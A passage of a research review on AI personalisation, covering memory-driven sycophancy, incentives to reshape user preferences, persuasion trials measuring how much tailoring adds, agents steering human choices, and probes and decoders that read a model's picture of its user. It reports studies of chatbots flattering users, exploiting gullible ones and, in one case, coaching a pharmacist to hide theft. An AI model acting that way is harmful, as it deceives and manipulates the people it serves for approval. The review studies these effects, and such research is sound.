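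That study used feedback from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that, unlike with users, the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn what works on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements and found only a slight average preference for agreement. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

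Companies have also trained models on signals from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that was trained to earn "Love" reactions. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because friendly goodbyes had often earned that reaction. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Meta did not train directly on such signals and used them only to help rank candidate replies. These cases show that users' approval can reward superficial charm, but a model that says a warm goodbye to everyone isn't tailoring its influence to each user.

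### Does memory make models more sycophantic?

Sycophancy here means agreeing with users or flattering them when they need to hear something else. It usually begins with something the user has just said. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains that memory can prolong it, because software can retrieve a user's old belief and give it to the model without the user repeating it.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the writer was in the wrong. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic when the model had no information about the user, and by how many percentage points that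 rate changed when the model received the user's conversations or a memory profile drawn from them.

| Model | No information | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

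Some of the increase in sycophancy does not come from information about the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the information in the profiles.

A second test in the same study gives clearer evidence that the model's inferences matter. Two of the models explained political topics, and participants rated how well each explanation matched their own views. The explanations moved towards a participant's views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views accurately.

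Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from a particular invented person. A one-paragraph profile of that person raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science lowered the rate by 1.5 points. When that conversation came between the correct profile and the message, the total increase fell to 2.4 points.

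A profile therefore has to fit the message to raise agreement. However, an unrelated profile may have no effect on the model's response, so this comparison doesn't show which details of the right profile cause the extra agreement. Conversations with a different invented person also raised the rate slightly, which suggests that some of the effect comes from personal conversation in general.

Memory software can make the problem worse by leaving out information. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a related question with a known answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the history switched to the answer that fitted the mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it saw the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time with Mem0, a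 commercial memory system that extracts short notes. With two other memory systems, it switched 34.3% and 18.1% of the time. On science questions, the rate stayed below 4% throughout.

Mem0 tended to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's correction. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0 recorded that, and the rate fell to 6.9%. In a separate comparison on moral questions, the rate was 31.2% when the prompt presented the notes as memories and 20.0% when it presented them as chat history. A model may treat a user's moral belief as a request to answer by that user's standards when the belief is labelled as a memory.

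Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and also checked how well the model could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be wrong | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The warning slightly weakened recall. Including the assistant's messages often led Mem0 to record the mistake and its correction as one contradictory user belief. Summaries worked best, but the researchers' version could not update old ones, so errors and contradictions would build up.

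### When changing the user pays

Sycophancy caters to beliefs the user already has. A system can also increase its reward by changing what the user wants, and several formal accounts describe when it has an incentive to do so.

One account uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect an agent's decision, the things it affects and its reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) defines a control incentive, which an agent can have over something only if a path leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. For example, a lecturer can control attendance by not putting lectures online, but can't control whether students fall ill. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives an informal test, which is whether the agent would care about its effect on this one thing if it could choose that effect separately from all its others.

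For a chatbot, the worrying path is:

reply → user's preferences → approval

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes designing the objective to ignore such a path. The agent would then gain nothing by changing the user's preferences, though it might still change them by accident. Designing such an objective requires knowing what causes what. Records of what users liked are not enough, because *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that two causal diagrams can predict exactly the same data while only one represents the incentives correctly.

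This remedy also would not have stopped the chatbot that targeted gullible users. The chatbot detected which users were already gullible and chose its replies accordingly, so it could exploit them even without an incentive to change them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines whose preferences should count if the system can change them. It replaces the usual single reward function with a family, R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's current preferences. The same event can then have a different value before and after those preferences change.

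Suppose a news app can either show someone the long reports they like, which are worth 5 to them, or show them angry clips until they come to prefer those. The clips are then worth 8 by the person's new preferences but only 1 by their old ones. An app that maximises satisfaction, judged by the preferences the person has at the time, chooses the clips. Judging by the original preferences favours the reports, but the same rule would stop a music teacher from helping a pupil to enjoy jazz. The paper compares eight such rules and concludes that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

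*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tests a compromise on simulated users. It penalises a recommender for moving users away from their initial preferences and from those they would have developed from random recommendations. The table shows the value of the recommender's choices by each standard.

| Whose preferences count | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
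| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty lowers satisfaction, as an ordinary recommender would measure it, by about 30%. It also treats welcome changes as harmful if they move users away from the reference points.

Simpler remedies also have drawbacks. A developer who doesn't train on user feedback gives up a free source of information about what individuals find useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for correction, but that profile may include an eating disorder that should change the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses training models to promote users' wellbeing, which means choosing between what people want now and what they say they want after reflection. It also warns that rewarding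 true statements can backfire by teaching models subtler forms of deception.

### Telling help from manipulation

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, describes manipulation as influence that disregards people's interests or goes against them. The rule of thumb from Choi and colleagues is instead whether a fully informed user would endorse the tailoring. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) suggests a third test, that tailoring should ideally change a reply's tone and warmth but not what the model presents as true.

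All three tests give the same result in an example from Williams and colleagues. A simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem wants to sell medicine from her pharmacy and replace it after a win. Her profile says that she trusts the chatbot even when its advice seems questionable. The trained chatbot calls the theft a temporary loan and tells her how to hide it. She could lose her job if she follows this advice, and the reply misrepresents what she is doing. She might welcome it at the time, since she had asked for reassurance, but she would hardly endorse it if she knew that the chatbot encourages people like her because they reward it, and advises others differently.

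Tailored influence is harder to judge in rehabilitation. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that a robot may keep patients engaged by avoiding difficult exercises that they need. Suppose instead that a robot infers that a patient gives up when discouraged, so it starts with easy exercises, exaggerates the patient's progress, and gradually makes the exercises harder. This may serve the patient's interests, because exercises don't help someone who has quit, but it also misleads the patient about their progress.

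Whether the patient would endorse this depends on when someone asks. A patient who feels deceived halfway through may be grateful after recovering. But gratitude is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, because successful influence can produce it, just as the news app produced a taste for angry clips. It is better to ask beforehand whether the robot may adjust the exercises and encouragement to keep the patient going.

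Judging each part of the tailoring separately also helps. Starting with easy exercises passes all three tests if the patient agrees and the harder ones follow in time. The false progress reports are unnecessary if honest encouragement works as well. The tests still conflict if a patient knowingly asks for flattering reports, because an informed person has then endorsed being misled.

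## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Real people may be harder to influence than the simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and a chatbot may persuade real people well without knowing who they are. Suppose a chatbot shifts someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale after reading their profile, and by 9 points without the profile. Tailoring then adds only 1 point, but a trial that compares the tailored chatbot with no conversation would measure the full 10-point shift.

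To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers need to use the same model with the same goal and give it information about the person in a random half of the conversations. Few have done so. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) use work by Lin and colleagues to show how easily results can mislead without this comparison. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion in which the chatbot tailored its answers to each participant's political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. Their fourth experiment included a group that received untailored answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

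Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose argument A moves parents by 10 points and everyone else by 6, argument B does the reverse, and half of the audience are parents. Sending everyone the same argument moves people by 8 points on average, while sending each group its better argument moves them by 10. But if A works better on both groups, it doesn't help to know who is a parent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a persuader with personal information has strictly more options than one without, so researchers should ask which kind of tailoring works best and by how much. That is true of an ideal persuader, but a real model can use the information badly and do worse than it would without it.

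### Debates with six personal facts

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table shows how much each kind of opponent raised the odds that participants agreed more with the other side after the debate, compared with a human opponent without this information. The brackets give 95% intervals, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

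| Opponent | No information | Six facts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | baseline | −15.7% (−42.2 to +23.0) |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% (−16.2 to +77.3) | +81.2% (+26.0 to +160.7) |

GPT-4 with the six facts was clearly more persuasive than a human without them, but isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by about 49%. The interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so tailoring may have had a large effect or none.

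The original paper reported this difference as significant, with a P value of 0.04. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error, which raised the P value to 0.07. They now write that this comparison alone can't establish that tailoring gives GPT-4 an extra advantage. Only 150 people debated each version, which is too few to measure anything but a large effect.

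### A small gain in a very large trial

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. They tailored the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they put the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it into the prompt. They also trained models on successful conversations that included this information and nine demographic and political facts. Finally, they trained a reward model to pick, from a set of possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that person.

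On average, tailoring added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No tailoring method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. The average persuasive conversation moved people by about 9.4 points, so tailoring contributed around a twentieth of that, much less than other changes did.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
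| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, trained differently after the pre-training stage | 3.50 |

The two trials do not contradict each other. Suppose people's final opinions, after allowing for where they started, vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. A trial with 150 people in each group could then reliably detect only differences of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points would take about 34,000 people per group. A small trial is therefore likely to miss the effect of tailoring, and if it finds a significant effect, it will probably overestimate its size.

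### Why covering every argument can replace tailoring

A persuader with time to make thirty arguments doesn't have to guess which one will work, as it would if it could make only one. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 that were told to persuade by providing information. The models moved people by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

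The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a longer list is more likely to contain the argument to which the listener is most receptive. If so, making many claims does much of what tailoring is meant to do, and knowing the listener in advance would save time but add little persuasion.

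This may also explain why tailoring looks more promising in debates and single messages. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument mattered more. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ChatGPT wrote messages matched to people's psychological traits. Matched messages did better in 30 of 33 tests, and significantly better in 20, when chance alone would produce one or two significant results. But the tests measured attitudes and intentions rather than what people did.

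### When the guess is wrong or the tailoring shows

Salvi and Hackenburg gave their models facts that people had reported about themselves. A system that has to infer those facts will sometimes get them wrong. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, combined 41 studies of software that predicts people's personalities from their online traces, then sends them matching messages. The predictions explained only about 5% of the variation in personality.

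That corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. A predictor this weak would put people on the correct side of the average for a trait such as extraversion about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a matching message gains 1 point and a mismatched one loses 1, the average gain is 0.57 − 0.43, or 0.14 points. When Perla and colleagues controlled for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of inferring and tailoring was close to zero.

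Mismatched tailoring seems to make messages less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong type of person worked less well than generic ones. A trial that compares matched messages with mismatched ones will therefore exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, because part of the difference comes from the mismatched messages doing worse than generic ones.

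Language models can infer someone's sex or country much more accurately than these programs inferred personality. But better inference would not remove the other limit, which is that tailoring added little in Hackenburg's trial even when the information was correct. Demographic facts may be poor guides to what persuades someone, since a 40-year-old woman with a degree could care about a policy for many reasons. But the prompts in that trial also included people's own reasons for their opinions, and these didn't produce a large gain either.

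Tailoring can even backfire if it is obvious. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for its risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but the tailored one said it would explain them in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, and added suitable analogies.

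With a neutral tone, the tailored assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than the plain one did. A warm tone with praise and emojis, without tailoring, also made the assistant less persuasive. An assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the plain one. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the added analogies may have diluted the argument because they added no information about the budget. The experiment shows that adding personal references to an argument can weaken it, but it did not test choosing different arguments for different people.

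The assistant's effect on decisions was the same with or without tailoring: between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Perla and colleagues likewise found that messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. AI persuasion can change what people do. In the later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with Claude raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But that experiment did not compare tailored appeals with untailored ones.

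### Adapting during the conversation

A chatbot without a profile can still adjust to what the person writes. The untailored conversations in these trials therefore probably involved some tailoring, and the comparison measures only the effect of giving the model information about the person in advance. The 3-point advantage of conversations over fixed messages may partly reflect such adjustments, although conversations are also longer and more engaging. To separate these effects, researchers could compare normal conversations with ones in which the model argues at the same length but isn't shown the person's replies.

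*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to people's heart rate and pupil size. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets that measured both, and each had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements at every turn and was instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the model might receive their measurements.

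The measurements were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's view on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards that view in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. A shift of 0.57 points is almost a tenth of the scale and would be more than twenty times the effect of tailoring in Hackenburg's trial, but the lower end of the interval is only a hundredth of the scale.

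The cause is also unclear, because the model received the instructions about tone only when it received the measurements, and these instructions may have changed its style for everyone. When it received both, 68% of its replies contained questions, compared with 92% otherwise, which may have made it sound more certain. Giving the model another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would show whether the live measurements mattered.

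### Steering choices with a learned model of the chooser

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, steered people without using any arguments. Their agent controlled the rewards that people received for their choices. In the main task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, when a choice paid off. The agent tried to make them prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to do this in three steps:

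1. The researchers trained a recurrent network on 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. The network learned to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning against this network, which stood in for a human player. The agent earned reward whenever the network chose the target.
3. In games with new people, the network followed each person's choices and kept a running summary of them, much like a latent strategy. The agent used the summary to decide where to place the next reward.

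The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The agent relied on timing. It placed rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. If someone tended to switch back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, the agent put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

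The steering depended on having a suitable model of the chooser. In simulations with the network trained on people, the agent built for people got the network to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for an agent built to exploit a standard learning algorithm. This compares a model of people in general with a model of that algorithm. Measuring how much the agent gained by following each individual would require a comparison with a fixed schedule of rewards that was the same for everyone, which Dezfouli and colleagues did not test.

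Another of their experiments suggests that general knowledge of people is sometimes enough to influence them. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. An agent decided when the rare symbols appeared, without any information about the individual participant. It put more of them towards the end, when people tended to make mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

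The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any number of them with the agent. The investment tripled, and the agent decided how much to return. An agent trained to maximise its own earnings made generous repayments at first, especially to people who had invested little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another agent, trained to make both sides' total earnings equal, also built trust early but then repaid in proportion to the investment. Both came closer to their goals than random repayments did. The same model of human investors therefore helped one agent to exploit people and the other to treat them fairly.

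These agents decided every reward or symbol that a person saw, which is far more control than a chatbot normally has. The games were also short, and participants had only cents at stake. The results show that a learned model of human choices can be accurate enough for an agent to exploit, so the findings are more relevant to apps that control rewards and notifications than to political arguments.

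### Influence over weeks

The most important and least tested case is a system that tries to influence someone over weeks of conversation and updates its model of them as it learns what works. Results from a single conversation probably understate what such a system could do, because the system starts with little information and has few chances to correct a wrong guess. Many assistants already keep memories between conversations, and training on user approval could lead them to use those memories to influence people.

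*Tailored to you* compared chatbots with and without personal information about their users. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile based on a survey, or neither. People felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice over time, but closeness grew at the same rate in all three groups. Neither form of tailoring made people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

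After the first session, people in both tailored groups were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take advice than those in the untailored group. The chatbot with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, so information from memory can't explain the difference. The instructions to personalise probably caused it, which fits Yazan and colleagues' finding that obvious tailoring can backfire.

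Memory may still have had an effect that would grow over time. In an additional analysis, the number of personal details that people shared rose by about 0.16 per session without tailoring and 0.25 with memory. If that continued, a chatbot with memory would have more and more details to use in tailoring its replies. But five days is too short to tell, and these chatbots gave advice without trying to persuade people of a particular view.

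*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected longer records of persuasion. Each of its 770 Italian participants had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and reported after each one how far their opinions had changed. Other researchers can use these records to study who changes their mind and when. But the records can't show what tailoring adds, because nobody was randomly assigned to a tailored or untailored version.

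Several studies measured how long persuasion lasts, again without testing tailoring. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted the moral judgements of about 50 people, and the shift was still present two weeks later. In the 2025 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In their later study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

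Repeated conversations could offset this fading. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the total shift right after each conversation would approach 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which nobody has shown. People may have less room left to shift, or may learn to anticipate the persuasion, as drivers did after repeatedly meeting the same pushy car.

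To test whether a chatbot learns how to influence individuals, a trial could give it the same persuasive goal for several weeks with three groups of people. The chatbot would keep its memories of each person in the first group, start afresh each time in the second, and receive a stranger's memories in the third. If it does learn how to influence individuals, its advantage in the first group should grow each week. If people learn to resist it, or if the facts alone account for most of the persuasion, results should stay similar across the three groups.

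## Reading the user model inside a language model

The persuasion trials gave chatbots information about people and measured how far those people's opinions moved. The trials could not show how a chatbot interpreted the information, or whether it formed any model of the person. Researchers with access to a network's internal numbers can look for such a model directly, but it is hard to be sure they have found one.

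### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers. A token's activation can contain information from all the earlier text, so the end of a message is a natural place to look for what the model has inferred about the writer.

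A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

P(woman) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total w·h + b into a probability, as in the reward models described earlier. Researchers record activations from conversations with users whose gender is known, then adjust w and b until the probe separates the women from the men. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For the activation (1, 0.5), the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the probe gives a 73% chance that the user is a woman.

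*Steering* changes the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + α · v

The direction v is often the average activation for women minus the average for men, and α sets the strength of the edit. Adding (1, 0) to the activation in the example raises the total to 3 and the probe's estimate to 95%. Any edit in the right direction changes the probe's estimate, so this alone doesn't show that the edit affects what the model writes. If the model now suggests a dress for a wedding when it would have suggested a suit, it uses something that lies along that direction.

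Four methods build on these ideas.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | An activation | A probability for one trait | It may detect the user's words rather than a user model |
| Question-answering decoder | Activations and a question | An answer in words | It may guess, or make inferences of its own |
| Belief self-distillation | An activation | 128 numbers that researchers can read, edit and write back | Editing one trait changes others |
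| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A few short passages of text | It invents details |

### What a probe's accuracy can establish

In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used the probes to build a dashboard that shows users the chatbot's model of them. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but the conversations were role play, written to reveal the trait being probed.

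A probe could do well on such conversations without finding a user model. In a talk, Viegas (2024), a co-author of the study, gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The socioeconomic probe classifies this user as wealthy. It may be detecting the model's estimate of the user's wealth, or only the model's association between Rolls-Royces and money.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe's score against two reference points. The *floor* is what a simple method can predict from the text, without any access to the model. The *ceiling* is the best that any method could do with the full text. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the model computes its activations from that same text. The gap between the two is the *headroom*, and a probe recovers this share of it:

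U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of the studies that Garg reanalysed has a convincing result. Its probes learned to distinguish true from false statements using comparisons between numbers, then classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. A classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons was 49% accurate on the translations, no better than chance. The probes therefore closed 94% (0.48/0.51) of the gap between that classifier's accuracy and 100%. The wording of the comparisons doesn't help with judging translations, so the probes must have detected something the model had computed.

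Chen and colleagues' user probes did not measurably outperform a classifier that Garg trained on short sequences from the text of the conversations. The classifier identified users' traits 92% to 98% of the time, and it did just as well when it saw only the user's side. The probes used for reading traits all scored within the margin of error of the classifier, and a second set, used for steering, scored below it.

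With so little headroom, the share recovered is almost uninformative. Suppose the floor is 95%, the ceiling is 100% and the probe scores 96%. The probe has recovered 20% of the headroom, but if its true accuracy were one point lower or higher, the share would be zero or 40%.

Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' traits. Llama may well have inferred everyone's age, but age was too easy to tell from the conversations for the scores to show this. When the classifier was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Testing the probes the same way would leave more room for them to outperform the classifier. Making the conversations vaguer would help only up to a point. A chat about a jammed printer, for example, may contain no clue to the user's age, in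 which case neither the probes nor the classifier could do better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues also steered the chatbot, changing its answers by editing its activations. This is separate evidence because a mere word count would have no influence on what the model writes, so the result shows that the model uses the directions they found. Part of the Rolls-Royce question remains open, because an edit towards "wealthy" could make the model mention expensive things in general without changing its estimate of the user.

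*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* takes more care to distinguish users' traits from the words they use. Its probes were trained on 2,500 dialogues in which users stated their own gender, race and class but also mentioned someone different. A poor user might mention a rich neighbour, for example, so the word "rich" alone did not indicate the user's class. A quarter of the prompts were in languages other than English.

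The study then applied these probes to users who gave only a name or an occupation. In Magistral, a French model, the gender probe scored a typically female first name higher than a typically male one in about 99% of pairs. In Qwen3, a Chinese model, the gender estimate for each occupation closely followed the real share of women in that job, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A classifier that had only learned phrases like "I'm a woman" should score low on this test, because names and job titles contain no such phrases, although the study did not calculate this baseline. Steering along the race direction also shifted the models' guesses about the origin of a user's parents between Nigeria and France.

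### Decoders that answer questions

Researchers have to train a new probe for every trait. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) instead trained a language model, called a decoder, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Choi and colleagues used this approach to build decoders for the user models in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

Choi and colleagues evaluate a decoder against the model's revealed belief about the user rather than the truth. To measure that belief, they add follow-up requests to a conversation, such as a request for a short biography of the user. For each answer, another model estimates the probability that the answer assumes each possible value of a trait, such as gender. The revealed belief is the value with the highest average probability. If eight of ten biographies clearly describe a man, the revealed belief is "male", even if the user is a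 woman.

A decoder then has to meet two conditions:

- *Consistency:* what the decoder reads from the activations matches the model's revealed belief.
- *Control:* if researchers edit the activations until the decoder reads a different value, the model's revealed belief changes to that value as well.

The training examples covered 74 traits, with another six held back for testing. In each example, an instruction to the model revealed something about the user, such as that they exercised a few times a month. The user then asked a question where this mattered, such as how many calories to eat. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the model's answer reflected the trait, and did so more than it would have without the instruction. They needed the comparison because a model may assume by default that a user has a trait, such as being American. This left about 79,000 examples for the smaller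 model and 110,000 for the larger one.

The decoder starts as a copy of the model it will examine. It receives the activations in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question such as "What does the model believe the user's nationality is?" The activations come only from the user's message, so the decoder has to find whatever information the model carried over from the instruction.

The most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had reported their gender in a survey. The decoder for the smaller model identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. A good decoder should match the revealed belief more often than the user's real gender, because it should report a man when the model misclassifies a woman as a man. The decoder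 also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' real gender.

The revealed belief is hard to measure because the follow-up request can create the assumption it is meant to detect. When Choi and colleagues asked the model for a story about the user, it nearly always wrote about a woman. Only the requests for a biographical summary and an obituary worked well, and only for gender in the smaller model. The researchers also kept only the conversations in which these two requests gave the same result, so the 73% describes cases where the model's assumption was fairly stable.

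For the larger model, the researchers could compare the decoder's answers only with users' real gender. The decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two ways of asking the model directly. Guessing randomly between "man" and "woman" would have done about as well as the decoder, so the result is stronger evidence that direct questions work poorly than that the decoder works well. The researchers suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

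To test whether they could control the model through the decoder, Choi and colleagues wrote ten questions and the answers they wanted the decoder to give, for instance that the user lives in Lebanon rather than Switzerland. They then adjusted the model's activations in 20 small steps to make those answers more probable, and put the edited activations back into the model. When the decoder read only a middle layer, its answer changed but the model's behaviour changed much less. When the decoder read every layer, the model's behaviour usually changed too.

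The two decoders were about equally good at reading, so a test of reading alone would have missed this difference. One possible explanation is that an edit to a single layer can exploit quirks of the decoder without changing what the model relies on. Similarly, a decoder trained on the more general data from Pan and colleagues read some traits almost perfectly, but steering with it worked significantly worse.

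Because the decoder itself guided the edits in the control test, Choi and colleagues also tried edits made without it. They found 14 neurons, individual units in the network, that strongly affected whether the smaller model identified a user as French. Increasing the activity of these neurons made the model more likely to give France as the user's country, and the decoder's reading changed along with the model's answer. Neurons for India and South Korea gave similar results. The decoder was not trained on such edits, so this is good evidence that it tracks something the model uses.

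However, a decoder is a full language model, so it might make inferences that the first model never made. If the activations contain traces of a recipe for kimchi stew, the decoder could infer that the user may be Korean even if the first model did not. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk by passing the activations through a short list of learned concepts before they reach the decoder. This ties each answer to particular concepts that people can inspect.

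### Distilling a model's own answers

Most of these methods first learn to read the user model, then use the result for steering. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) train reading and steering together, using two copies of the same language model and its own answers instead of labels.

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user's income is low, middle or high. Its probabilities for the options, averaged over several wordings and orders, are the target b.
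2. The first copy reads the conversation. A matrix A compresses the activation of the last token into a vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. The second copy sees a question about the user but not the conversation. Another matrix, B, adds the vector to its activation: h′ = h + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B to make the second copy's probabilities, b̂, match the target. It minimises KL(b, b̂), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them.

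Suppose the model assigns a 70% chance that the user is a man and 30% that she is a woman. If the second copy assigns 50% to each, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. It is zero when the two agree. The second copy can learn about the user only through the vector, so training has to fill the vector with whatever the model needs to answer the questions.

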